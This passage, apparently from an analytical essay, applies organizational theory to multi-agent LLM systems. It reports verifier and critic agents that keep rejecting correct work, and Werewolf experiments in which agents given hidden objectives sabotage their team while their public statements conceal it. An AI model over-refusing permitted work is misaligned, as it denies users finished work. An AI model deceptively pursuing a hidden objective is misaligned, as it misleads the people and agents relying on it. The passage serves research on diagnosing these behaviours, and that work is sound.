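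*Administrative Behavior* offers little on that point. The essay *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* criticizes the book for assuming cooperation and leaving out mixed motives and conflicts of interest, although it grants that Simon raised conflicts between units when he discussed loyalty. The criticism seems fair for the 1947 book. But Koumakhov argues that Simon's account of identification also involved people's values, which would make it broader than the view that limited attention explains everything. Gibbons thinks both perspectives are necessary but, if forced to choose, finds March's question more useful for understanding real organizations.

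### Departments that differ and still cooperate

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch found in *Organization and Environment* (1967) that the difference between departments, which both readings treat as a problem, could also be an advantage. They used interviews and questionnaires to compare managers in six plastics firms, two packaged-food firms and two container firms.

Lawrence and Lorsch measured how much departments differed in their goals, time horizons, style of dealing with colleagues and formality of structure. Sales managers cared most about customers, and production managers about costs and efficiency. Both worked toward results they would see fairly soon, while research scientists thought much further ahead. Lawrence and Lorsch called the size of these differences "differentiation", and the quality of cooperation between departments "integration".

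Large differences between departments generally made cooperation harder. The most successful plastics firms still cooperated well despite large differences, and they relied heavily on people or departments whose job was to integrate the others' work. The container firms worked in a steadier market, where departments needed to differ less and the ordinary chain of command could coordinate them.

The successful integrators had goals and time horizons between those of the departments they dealt with. Their influence came more from knowing the subject than from rank. They brought disagreements into the open instead of smoothing them over or forcing a decision, and they expected their rewards to depend on the success of the whole product. Simon's and March's explanations could each account for part of this, since a well-informed go-between helps compensate for limited attention, and a shared reward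 reduces the conflict of interest.

Ten firms are too few to show that integrators caused the success. Profitable firms may find it easier to afford integrators or to hire good ones. The measurements also don't show how the departments came to differ, because people with long time horizons may choose to work in research. Still, the plastics firms are evidence that an organization can keep its specialists' separate outlooks and manage the resulting conflict. An integrating department is also one more specialized subunit, so this remedy carries some of the risk that Selznick described.

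### What each process requires

A short-lived subagent with a narrow assignment and a brief message from its orchestrator already meets the conditions for narrowed attention and filtered information. The other processes require more. In people, identification and careers develop over years of membership. Precedent requires at least a record of earlier decisions, which some agents have in a notes folder. Agents receive no salary, so their closest equivalent to pay is the reward that developers use in training. The table lists what each process requires in people.

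| Process | Memory | Lasting membership | Pay or another personal stake | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed attention | only for trained habits of noticing | no | no | no |
| Filtered information | only of what has arrived | no | no | yes, or someone else who selects what arrives |
| Social identification | yes | usually | no | yes, or at least a group to belong to |
| Rewards and careers | of what has earned rewards before | for promotion, but not for a bonus | yes | no |
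| Precedent | yes, or a written record | no, if the record outlasts the members | no | no, though they help to enforce it |

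## Telling commitment apart from obedience, missing information and error

A verifier is an agent that checks other agents' work, as the critic does in the booking-program team. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier that kept rejecting search agents' answers even though the agents had already found what the task required. They cite March and Simon's account of subgoals and conclude that the verifier was "overweighting its own goal of admitting only answers beyond doubt".

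That explanation may be right, but it is based on an illustration of repeated rejections, and obedience, missing information or error could also produce such rejections.

### What counts as commitment

An agent that keeps pursuing its role objective counts as committed only if it knows that doing so harms the system goal and is free to act differently. Suppose the orchestrator shows the critic that all the tests pass, tells it that the user is waiting, and allows it to approve the code. A committed critic would still write FAIL because of a variable name.

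An agent is obedient rather than committed to a subgoal when its instructions leave it no choice. For example, if a critic's role prompt forbids approving any code with an unclear name, the critic is doing what its builder asked when it rejects such code, even if the result is unhelpful.

A critic may lack the information it needs to recognize the harm, such as the user's deadline or the fact that another round costs money. Subagents often lack such information because they depend so heavily on the orchestrator's message.

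A critic can also have all the information and be free to approve, but reject correct code because of a factual error. For example, it might mistake 2100 for a leap year and so judge that rejecting the code helps the user.

It is hard to say when a language model "knows" something, because a model can register information in its context without using it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the internal states of six language models with their answers, both before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Simple classifiers could use the internal states to separate human-written German texts from AI-written ones, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. A critic might similarly register that the user is waiting without this affecting its verdict.

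A more workable test is to give the same information to a copy of the model without the critic's role. If that copy uses the information correctly, the builder can reasonably treat the critic as knowing it too.

Scores for how well agents play their roles do not help distinguish commitment from obedience. A rubric in *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) rates how well a response fits the agent's own subgoal and whether its tone, vocabulary and reasoning fit the role, so an obedient critic and a committed critic could both get full marks.

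### When a verifier should accept an answer

Even a perfectly sensible verifier sometimes rejects correct work, because it cannot be certain. Suppose it thinks an answer is correct with probability p. Accepting a wrong answer costs L = 10, and sending work back costs c = 2 in all, whether or not the answer was right. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − p)L, so accepting is better when

(1 − p)L < c, that is, when p > 1 − c/L = 0.8.

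*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives an equivalent rule for models that may decline to answer. The risk of error worth tolerating is the penalty for declining divided by the penalty for an error, which is 2/10 in this example.

A critic prompted to pass only what is beyond doubt may use a cut-off of 0.99 instead. That would be right only if the loss from rework were 0.1. At p = 0.9, this critic sends the answer back at a loss of 2, when the expected loss from accepting it would have been 1.

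Another critic might use the right cut-off but wrongly estimate p as 0.7. It would then calculate an expected loss of 3 from accepting, which is more than 2, and reject the same answer.

| Critic | Its estimate of p (true value 0.9) | Its cut-off | Verdict | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with the right cut-off | 0.9 | 0.8 | accept | 1 |
| Accurate, but too strict | 0.9 | 0.99 | reject | 2 |
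| Mistaken, with the right cut-off | 0.7 | 0.8 | reject | 2 |

The orchestrator receives FAIL from both of the last two critics, so one rejection cannot reveal its cause.

Before calling a critic too strict, a builder also has to decide which gains and losses to count. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, study models that either answer a question or decline. They give a correct answer a value of 1 and set the cut-off for answering at (L − C)/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer and C is the penalty for declining needlessly. With L = 10 and C = 2, the cut-off is about 0.73. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use the same value for a correct answer but let the model decline without penalty, which raises the cut-off to about 0.91. An answer with a 0.9 probability of being correct therefore passes the first cut-off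 but narrowly misses the second.

Many verifiers can also run a further check. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) show in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that the best policy is to accept, reject or run a stronger check, whichever has the lowest expected loss at the given p. Suppose a decisive test of the booking program adds a loss of 0.5. At p = 0.9, the expected loss from running it is 0.7, which is the 0.5 for the test plus a 10 percent chance that the code is wrong and needs rework, with a loss of 2. This is lower than the expected loss from either accepting or rejecting outright. The calculation works only if the verifier's estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the answers it rates at 0.9 are correct.

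### What many verdicts can reveal

A builder can learn more by giving the critic many answers whose correctness is already known. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments under uncertainty, then separates two aspects of its performance. Let H be the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects and F the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

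sensitivity = z(H) − z(F), and criterion = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity measures how well the critic tells wrong answers from correct ones. The criterion measures how readily the critic rejects answers, with lower values for stricter critics.

Suppose one critic rejects 84 of 100 wrong answers and 16 of 100 correct ones, while another rejects 98 of the wrong answers and 50 of the correct ones. Both tell good work from bad about equally well, with a sensitivity of about 2, but the criterion is 0 for the first critic and about −1 for the second. The second critic's stricter criterion lowers its accuracy to 74 percent, compared with 84 percent for the first. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured over-rejection this way in *Beyond Accuracy* and point out that correcting low sensitivity requires a more capable model, whereas correcting a badly placed criterion requires changing how much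 doubt leads to a rejection.

The criterion also reflects habits unrelated to doubt. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 models whether using a certain tool was wise in a given situation. Most of the models whose criterion they could measure well answered Yes too rarely. They then reversed the question for 16 models, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that No now meant using it. In four of these models, the apparent caution was mostly a bias toward the word No. A critic might have a similar bias toward the word FAIL, so a builder should sometimes ask it whether the work needs changes instead of whether it passes.

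Some causes can't be distinguished even with a long record. A critic that underestimates every p by 0.1 and uses a cut-off of 0.8 rejects the same answers as an accurate critic with a cut-off of 0.9. Asking each critic for its estimate before its verdict may distinguish them, if it acts on the estimate it gives. But even an accurate critic with a cut-off of 0.99 is not necessarily committed, since it may be obeying its prompt or lack information about how much extra work a rejection creates.

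### Five tests

A builder can separate these causes by changing the critic's situation and checking whether it still rejects correct work. The table gives the predictions for each of the four causes acting alone, though real agents may have several.

| Test | Obedience | Missing information | Error | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the system goal and the costs | keeps rejecting if the prompt sets a fixed standard | accepts | keeps rejecting | keeps rejecting |
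| Show the agent that its role now does harm | keeps rejecting if the prompt allows no exceptions | accepts | accepts if the evidence corrects the mistake | keeps rejecting |
| Offer release from the role | accepts | keeps rejecting | keeps rejecting | keeps rejecting |
| Swap roles between copies | each copy follows its new prompt | behavior depends on what each copy has read | the new critic makes the same mistake | the former critic still looks for faults |
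| Vary how long the agent holds the role | no steady change | no change, unless the work reveals the costs | no steady change | rejects more over time, if commitment grows as it does in people |

The orchestrator could tell the critic that the user needs a working program, that a wrong answer loses 10 points and that another round loses 2. If the critic had set its cut-off elsewhere only because it lacked this information, the cut-off should move to about 0.8.

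However, models without a fault-finding role can also ignore penalties. Wang and colleagues varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100, with no penalty for declining to answer. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty made declining the better choice for most questions. Explicitly telling them to use their own confidence when deciding made almost no difference. They did better when the researchers decided for them whether to answer, by applying a cut-off to their stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions with high penalties, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09.

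Newer models don't necessarily make this choice better. Lei and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75 percent of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5. But it declined only 62 percent of the questions it should have declined, while GPT-5 declined 80 percent.

Telling a model what confidence threshold to use may work better than telling it how bad each outcome would be. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B declined more often when its instructions set a higher threshold. But it gave its own confidence too little weight, so a one-percentage-point increase in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point increase in the threshold.

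A critic that ignores the costs may not be committed to its subgoal. Each test needs a second copy of the same model for comparison, given the same information but a neutral instruction, such as "Decide whether to accept the work."

**Showing the harm.** The orchestrator tells the critic that the code is correct and that another rejection will hurt the user. The message should include evidence, such as the test output, because a good critic should not approve code just because someone says it works. Unlike stating the costs, this evidence can correct a factual mistake. The critic that put p at 0.7 would still reject the answer after being told the costs, but should accept it after seeing a decisive test result.

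**Offering release.** The orchestrator tells the critic that it may set its role aside and do whatever best serves the user. The orchestrator must not order the critic to approve, because that would only replace one instruction with another. If the critic was only being obedient and already knows about the harm, it should then accept the work.

The critic might also take the offer as a hint that the orchestrator wants approval. To check for this, the builder can make the same offer when the code is faulty. If the critic also approves the faulty code, it is giving up its role too easily, and its approval of good code is only weak evidence that it weighed the harm.

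Showing the critic the harm while also offering to release it is the test that best matches the definition of commitment. If the critic accepts the evidence, understands the offer and still rejects code that the comparison copy approves, neither obedience, missing information nor error explains the rejection well.

Suppose a critic rejects 60 of 100 correct answers, while a neutral copy rejects eight of the same answers. Stating the consequences reduces the critic's rejections to 40, adding test results reduces them to 25, and also offering release reduces them to 10. That leaves very little for commitment to explain. If the critic instead kept rejecting 60 throughout, commitment would become a serious possibility.

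**Swapping roles.** The builder swaps the role prompts of a coder and a critic that run on the same model, and leaves the rest of each copy's context unchanged. An obedient agent should change its behavior at once. A former critic that keeps looking for faults when it should be writing code has carried its old objective into the new role. The swap cannot detect commitment that depends entirely on the current role prompt, because it would disappear with the prompt. Repeating the test with fresh copies can help show whether the behavior came from the earlier work or from the model itself.

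**Varying time in the role.** The builder gives the critic the same piece of code after one, ten or fifty earlier reviews. If Selznick's account applies, the critic should make more needless rejections after fifty. But fifty reviews also make the context much longer, which alone can change a model's behavior.

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) deals with a similar problem, although it uses "commitment" to mean settling on a way of reasoning. It compared an instruction to commit to a strategy with filler text of the same length. On a measure of similarity inside the model, runs with neither scored 0.922, runs with filler 0.979 and runs with the instruction 0.995, so most of the increase came with the filler. For the critic, a fair comparison would be fifty pages of unrelated work. The builder could also vary how many of the earlier verdicts were FAIL, since a critic that has written FAIL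 fifty times may simply continue the pattern.

### Whether "commitment" is the right word

A common objection is that a prompted model cannot be committed to anything. People become attached to a department's goals over years, while a subagent has no career and usually no memory of earlier tasks. According to *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), current language models treat each turn as a fresh problem and take their objectives from the latest prompt. Ferreira (2026) similarly writes in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that a language model "may reason fluently without maintaining durable commitments". On this view, a critic that repeatedly rejects code is only responding to the same instruction each time.

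But the definition used here concerns what an agent does when it knows of the harm and is allowed to act differently, which requires neither a career nor lasting memory. Researchers on artificial agents have used the word "commitment" in a related way for decades. *Empty Commitments* (2026) traces it first to an agent's persistence in its own intentions and then to a relation between agents, such as a promise.

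Ferreira takes the idea of persistence from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that an intention, unlike a desire, limits what someone later considers. A person who has decided to take the train stops comparing flights. A critic that no longer considered approving the code would be committed in roughly this sense, even if the run lasted only ten minutes. Ferreira also argues that observers can only infer agency from patterns of behavior over time, which is another reason not to rely on a single verdict.

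The release test can check this objection. If the critic rejects code only because it keeps rereading an instruction, it should stop rejecting code when the orchestrator withdraws that instruction.

A harder problem is that a model may never be free to leave a role, since developers train models to follow instructions and an offer of release can be read as another instruction. One way to check is to release the same model from other roles. If it readily stops acting as a translator but continues as a critic, a general failure to understand release would not explain the difference. If it cannot leave any role, the tests cannot distinguish commitment from obedience in that model.

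The behavioral definition also supports a weaker conclusion than Selznick's. People who internalize a subgoal value it for its own sake, but an agent could meet the definition without valuing its role objective that way. Remedies that change people's loyalties, such as putting inspectors and carpenters on one team, might therefore have no effect on an agent that passes every test for commitment.

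Researchers also disagree more broadly about applying organizational concepts to language models at all. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, favor doing so, with changes. They note that employees' incentives come partly from contracts, while agents' incentives come from a reward function. They also think it is difficult to ascribe human-like agency to programs that have no body and no human experience. They add that standard theories of organization design do not account for how inconsistently agents keep to their roles over several turns.

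Their standard for a useful organizational principle is practical. For a system S, a principle H is constructive if it improves average performance R over a set of tasks, compared with a baseline principle H₀:

E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)].

The concept of commitment should meet a similar standard. It is useful only if some critics keep rejecting good work after builders have tried a better prompt, more information and a test run.

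## What a role prompt changes in an agent

A role prompt could make an agent better at one kind of work, as specialization does for people, or give it an objective of its own. It could also change little more than the agent's tone.

In March and Simon's loop, delegation first makes people more competent, because they practice on a narrow set of problems. A role prompt doesn't give the model any practice. In AgentForge, the same version of GPT-4o plays every role, so the tester starts with the same knowledge as the coder. The prompt can at most get the model to use skills it already has.

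### Role teams and single agents on equal budgets

Teams of agents often beat single agents, but they usually use much more computation. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (Ye, Yuan et al., 2026) compared the two on six benchmarks. With the small model Claude 3 Haiku, the team solved 80 percent of a set of programming problems and the single agent solved 62 percent. With the stronger GPT-4o, the team scored higher on three benchmarks and lower on three. In physics, the team scored 62 percent and the single agent scored 82 percent. The teams took 12 to 13 times as long to respond.

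In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this difference by giving single agents and teams the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates to reason before it answers. They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-70B and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 on questions that required linking several facts, such as where the founder of a company was born.

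One of the teams had four specialized roles. Two solvers each tried to answer the question, a fact extractor listed the key facts and constraints, and a skeptic pointed out pitfalls and other interpretations. Each role had a quarter of the budget, and an aggregator combined their work. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Four-role team |
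|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

Tran and Kiela set the first row aside because the models produce no useful reasoning with so few tokens. The single agent was ahead from 500 tokens up. Its lead peaked at 3.7 percentage points at 1,000 tokens and shrank after that.

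With a budget of 10,000 tokens, each of the four roles had 2,500, more than a single agent needed to reach 42.1 percent. Each solver could therefore work about as well as a lone agent, and the team also had a skeptic, a fact extractor and a second attempt. These additions raised the score by only about 0.2 percentage points. A skeptic with expertise in finding mistakes should have added more. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored slightly higher as a four-role team than as a single agent at this budget (72 percent against 69 on one set of questions, 45 against 43 on the other), but these differences are within the margin of error.

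Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect little from a team. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context that a single agent reads, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. Since the agents write M on the basis of C,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the context they came from, so an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

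Real models don't use their context perfectly, and a team can help when much of that context is corrupted. Tran and Kiela replaced some of the words in the context with random ones and compared a single agent with a team that worked through the question in steps. The single agent did better when they replaced 30 percent of the words, but the team did clearly better at 70 percent. The team had no specialized roles, such as a skeptic or fact extractor, so its advantage came from dividing the work into steps.

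The experiment used only text questions and gave the agents no tools. A tester that can run code in a sandbox has an advantage over an agent that can only read the code, but that advantage comes from the tool. Tran and Kiela also scored only the final answers, so their skeptic may have been better at finding pitfalls than a plain solver would have been, and the aggregator may have failed to use its remarks. Still, the results give a builder no reason to expect that the words "you are a skeptic" will make an agent more capable.

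### Four stakeholders and a table of payoffs

A role prompt might change an agent's goals without changing its abilities. *When Personas Override Payoffs* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) looked for this effect in a game about environmental policy. An industrialist could pollute or produce cleanly, a government could regulate or not, an activist could campaign or stay quiet, and a citizen could buy cheap products or green ones. One model played all four roles, with a separate prompt for each.

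The game had 53 scenarios, and each model played every scenario five times under each condition. The payoffs were meant to favor pollution and inaction in 12 economic scenarios, such as a debt crisis, and green choices in the other 41, such as a new carbon tax. In one version of the debt crisis, the industrialist received between 9.5 and 15 points for polluting and between −0.5 and 3 for clean production, depending on what the others did. An industrialist maximizing its own payoff would therefore always pollute.

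Manoranjan and Gaikwad counted how often the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could raise its payoff by changing only its own choice. In half of the conditions, each agent had a persona, a role prompt that describes a character. The industrialist's persona, for example, included the words "You prefer profitability and flexibility". In the other half, each agent had a neutral prompt to act as a player in a strategic game and choose its best response to the others. The agents either saw the full payoff table or had to infer the payoffs from the story.

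The next table shows how often the agents reached an equilibrium when they could see the payoffs.

| Model | Economic, with personas | Economic, without | Environmental, with personas | Environmental, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 93.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 90.2% | 50.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 65.0% | 97.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 90.0% | 74.6% | 16.6% |

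When the payoffs were hidden, no model got above 6.7 percent in the economic scenarios, with or without personas. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that agents with personas follow their identity instead of their incentives, and that the Qwen models can reason about payoffs when the personas are removed.

This is not evidence of commitment to a role objective, because each agent in the game has its own payoff and there is no system goal. A government that regulates during a debt crisis lowers its own score, but a user who wanted a good policy might be pleased with the choice.

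The agents did not always follow their roles' interests either. In every equilibrium they reached with personas, all four had chosen the green option, including the industrialist, who prefers profitability. This is weak evidence, since nearly all these equilibria came from environmental scenarios, where clean production had the highest payoff anyway. The economic scenarios with hidden payoffs are more informative, because the industrialist gave up profit there by choosing green. In those scenarios, all four Llama agents chose green in 45 percent of runs with personas and in 27 percent without them. For Mistral, the figures were 58 and 22 percent. Manoranjan and Gaikwad report the same direction for the two Qwen models, but their figures for those models conflict.

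The wording of the personas may explain part of this. The industrialist's persona also includes a warning that repeated scandals could bring harsh regulation, and the citizen's includes a line about green products leading to cleaner communities. The agent therefore gets information about consequences as well as a role. One Qwen industrialist acknowledged that the crisis favored polluting production but chose clean production, citing long-term stability and ethics. The model's general training could easily produce that answer.

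The row of zeros is also less dramatic than it looks, because an equilibrium requires all four agents to choose correctly. If each agent picked its best-paying action 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would do so in only 41 percent of runs. When agents with personas could see the payoffs in the economic scenarios, the study's totals imply that the four never all chose green and never all chose the opposite, so they must have split in every run. Perhaps the industrialist polluted while the activist campaigned, each as its role suggests. That would be better evidence for role objectives than the equilibrium rates are, but the totals don't show which agent made which choice.

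Removing the personas probably did not make the Qwen models good strategic reasoners either. Without personas, Qwen 32B reached an equilibrium in 90 percent of the economic runs but only 17 percent of the environmental ones. Removing the personas lowered its overall rate from 58 to 33 percent. A model that reasoned correctly from the payoffs should have done well in both kinds of scenario. The neutral prompt seems to have made Qwen 32B favor whichever option looked selfish. Qwen 7B reached 132 green equilibria in total but only 108 equilibria of any kind in the environmental scenarios. If these counts are right, at least 24 of its 39 economic equilibria were also green, rather than the selfish outcome that the economic scenarios were supposed to favor.

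The two prompts differ in more than the persona. The neutral prompt calls for a best response, while the persona prompt, as printed in the paper, calls only for "a concrete action". However, the paper describes all agents with visible payoffs as having instructions to find an equilibrium. A fairer test would use the same sentence about best responses in both prompts. It would also need newer models, since all four date from 2023 or 2024 and the largest has 32 billion parameters.

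A few sentences about a role can change what small models choose, even when they are given a table showing the payoff of each choice. But the change does not reliably favor the role's own interest.

### The same role with a different objective

The personas combined an identity, some information and a preference. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) isolated the objective by changing it for one player while keeping that player's role the same.

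Their agents played Werewolf, a party game about hidden identities. Two of the eight players are werewolves, who secretly choose someone to kill each night. The other six form the village team, which includes a seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player each night. During the day, everyone talks and then votes to expel someone. The village wins if it expels both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the villagers.

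In each game, one player's objective was for its own team to win, only to stay alive, or for the other team to win. Fauchard and colleagues ran 30 games for every combination of role, objective and model. The change in behavior is clearest in the doctor, which has to choose whom to protect every night. The table shows how often it chose itself.

| Model | Wants its team to win | Wants to survive | Wants the other team to win |
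|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 5.7% | 38.0% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 70.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.1% | 23.7% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.6% | 33.3% | 21.0% |

The doctor had the same title and power in all three columns, so the difference came from the stated objective. If the word "doctor" had strongly inclined the agent to save others, the agent would probably have resisted the new objective more than it did.

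These changes lowered the village's win rate, which was about 71 percent with ordinary objectives. One member whose only objective was survival lowered it by roughly 14 percentage points on average, although few of the individual comparisons were statistically significant with so few games. A saboteur lowered it significantly in every village role. The harm was greatest when the saboteur was the seer, who could use real discoveries to gain trust and then accuse an innocent player. In one case, this lowered the win rate by 57 points.

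Little of this was visible in what the agents said to each other. Fauchard and colleagues converted the agents' private reasoning and public statements into numerical representations of meaning and grouped them by similarity. The private reasoning fell into separate groups for the different objectives, but the public statements overlapped heavily. Votes and night actions also shifted with the objective. When asked, the other players mostly could not tell whether someone was pursuing a different goal. But players whose only goal was survival revealed their roles less often. Seers, for example, did so in 20 percent of their statements, compared with 36 percent when their goal was for the team to win.

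An orchestrator has the same difficulty as these players because it sees little besides a subagent's report. The subagent's actions are probably a better guide to its objective than its explanations.

The agents did not always achieve their objectives. *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game*, a conference abstract on a very similar experiment, reports that agents with altered objectives often achieved them. Fauchard and colleagues' results for the saboteurs fit that finding, but players whose only objective was to survive did not survive significantly more often, perhaps because a quiet player attracts suspicion.

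The experiment shows that a language model can pursue a narrow objective against its own team, with some skill and without announcing it. However, the doctor was following new instructions in its prompt to do exactly that, and no one offered to release it from them. Deception and treachery are also normal in Werewolf, so a coding agent might respond less strongly to the same kind of instruction. The models are newer than those in the persona game, but none is among the strongest of 2026.

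### Roles too weak to matter

Ye and colleagues worry about the opposite problem. They study automated workflows, in which an orchestrator invents the roles for each new task. They think the agents often ignore these roles and fall back on the generic objective they all learned in training.

In their explanation, an agent has to guess what its role requires. Suppose training makes a model nine times as likely to act as an agreeable assistant as a strict verifier. The orchestrator then sends a short role prompt that is three times as probable if it wants strictness than if it wants agreeableness. The odds of strictness rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of only 25 percent. If the agent then sees evidence that is twelve times as probable under strictness, such as an example of an error it should have caught, the odds rise to 36:9, or 80 percent.

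Ye and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about two agents with different roles. If the agents start with similar beliefs about what they should do, and interpret the evidence in similar ways, they will end up with similar beliefs. The probability that they act differently is then at most

δ = κ(2ε₁ + ε₂),

where ε₁ is the difference between their starting beliefs, ε₂ is the difference between their readings of the evidence, and κ is a factor that grows when the evidence is improbable. With κ = 2 and both differences at 0.02, the two agents act differently at most 12 percent of the time. If their roles call for different actions, at least one of them is wrong in the remaining 88 percent.

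The theorem describes what happens if a role prompt barely changes a model's beliefs, but whether that condition holds is disputed. In the Werewolf games, changing the agents' objective greatly altered their reasoning. Even similar beliefs can lead to different actions, because when two options are nearly tied, a tiny change in belief can make an agent that always takes the best option switch from one to the other.

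Ye and colleagues trained a small model to read the record of a team's work, identify the agent and step that went wrong, and propose a correction. They then gave this feedback to the team. On four benchmarks with GPT-4o, the feedback lowered the error rate by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Trying again without feedback lowered it by 0.2 points, generic feedback by 1.3, and feedback from GPT-4o by 0.5. GPT-4o also tended to give high ratings to failed work when reviewing it.

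The comparison with a second try makes it unlikely that the gain came from extra computing alone, but it doesn't show that the agents had lost track of their roles. Feedback that names the faulty step and suggests a repair would also help agents who knew their roles but had made a mistake in chemistry. More than half of the total gain came from one mathematics contest, where the team solved 12 of 30 problems instead of seven. A researcher could test the explanation directly by reminding each agent of its role, without mentioning any error, and seeing whether that helps as much as the feedback did.

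These experiments used Claude 3, 3.5 and 3.7 and two versions of GPT-4o, all released by early 2025. Newer models may follow role prompts more closely, which would reduce generic behavior but could increase over-literal behavior.

### Agents that give way

An agent can also lose its role during a conversation, which researchers call role drift. In one form, echoing, the agent adopts its partner's position or manner. For example, a critic might begin to defend the code after several exchanges with the coder.

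Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026) claim in *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* that agents with opposed objectives tend to drift into agreement. They simulated a financial firm's website, where one agent tried to get a visitor to contact an adviser and another played the visitor, with instructions to resist as a real person would. During development, they saw visitors come to agree without any real engagement, which they named "Sycophantic Collapse". They do not report how often it happened.

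Their main results only partly fit the claim. When the site agent had an ordinary prompt, the outcome depended almost entirely on which visitor it met. An impatient young visitor agreed to contact an adviser in 0.6 percent of conversations, and a visitor who was skeptical about fees agreed in 1.0 percent. Four other visitors, including one who was bereaved and one who valued continuity, agreed in at least 90 percent. If opposed agents generally ended up agreeing, the first two visitors should have agreed far more often. It seems more likely that each agent acted out its description, and that some descriptions suggest a person who would be glad to talk to an adviser.

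Liss and colleagues then added a control system, which raised the overall rate of contact from 46 to 78 percent. This is weak evidence about whether agents abandon their roles, because the system limited the resistance scores the visitor could report. For example, while resistance was falling, the visitor could not report a higher score than in the previous turn.

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of agents giving way. In one experiment, ten agents debated how to repair a smartphone that ran hot. Analysts, who had read customer reviews, wanted to slow down the processor. Engineers, who had read the diagnostic logs, had found a software fault and correctly wanted to patch it. A moderator, whose prompt gave it an initial preference for one of the plans, decided after five rounds.

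In eight runs, the moderator initially preferred a different plan from the majority, and in seven of them it switched to the majority's plan. In three of those seven, the majority consisted of engineers, so the moderator had switched to the correct plan. A moderator's job also includes weighing what others report, so changing its mind is not necessarily a failure.

In the second experiment, five agents worked on a medical case in sequence. The second agent recommended the correct treatment, and the third, a senior clinician whose prompt gave it strong biases, recommended a wrong one. The fourth, an auditor, checked for allergies, dosing errors and reasons not to use a drug, and the fifth wrote the final plan. In ten runs, the auditor and the final plan supported the correct treatment every time. In ten more runs, the prompts for the last two agents also described the clinician as highly experienced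 and included a warning that authorities can be wrong. Both agents supported the wrong treatment in all ten.

The auditor had the same role in both sets of runs, so a remark about a colleague was enough to reverse its verdict. Its instructions told it to stay out of clinical reasoning, and it may have concluded that the choice of treatment was up to the clinician. Even so, an auditor added for safety would not have protected a hospital in the runs where protection was needed.

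Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their wider set of experiments that agents with fixed roles follow them strictly, often without asking about unclear instructions. They found that agents did worst when the assignment was moderately ambiguous, because the agents' attempts to adapt clashed with its fixed parts. Agents did better with very clear assignments because they followed them, and with very vague ones because they adapted.

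Strict obedience and easy surrender could both occur because the role prompt is only one piece of text in the agent's context and competes with the payoffs, other agents' messages and the habits the model acquired in training. The Werewolf doctor had an explicit objective and a nightly decision directly relevant to it, whereas the medical auditor had a list of checks and no instruction about what to do when an experienced colleague disagreed with the guidelines. If so, adding one sentence telling the auditor to ignore seniority should restore much of its independence, and adding one about the cost of delay should restrain a critic that asks for endless changes. An agent that kept to its role objective despite such a sentence would be a better candidate for commitment than any of the agents in these experiments.

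## Testers and critics that reject too much or too little

Shen and colleagues come close to claiming that such agents already exist. They use "goal drift" for cases in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. A lone search agent drifts if it keeps searching for a film after finding the actress it needed. An agent in a team drifts when it puts its role objective above the task goal, which is how they explain the over-rejecting verifier described earlier.

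Shen and colleagues do not report how often that verifier rejected correct answers, but they built a supervisor for a team that includes a verifier and measured how the supervisor affected the team's results.

### A supervisor for a team of five

The team answers questions by searching Wikipedia. A planner splits up the question, two searchers look for evidence in parallel, a verifier checks what they deliver, and a summarizer writes the answer. All five agents run on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The supervisor, or "steering agent", runs on the somewhat stronger Qwen3-8B. Whenever one agent is about to hand its work to the next, the following happens:

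1. The steering agent reads the task, the earlier handoffs and the work under review.
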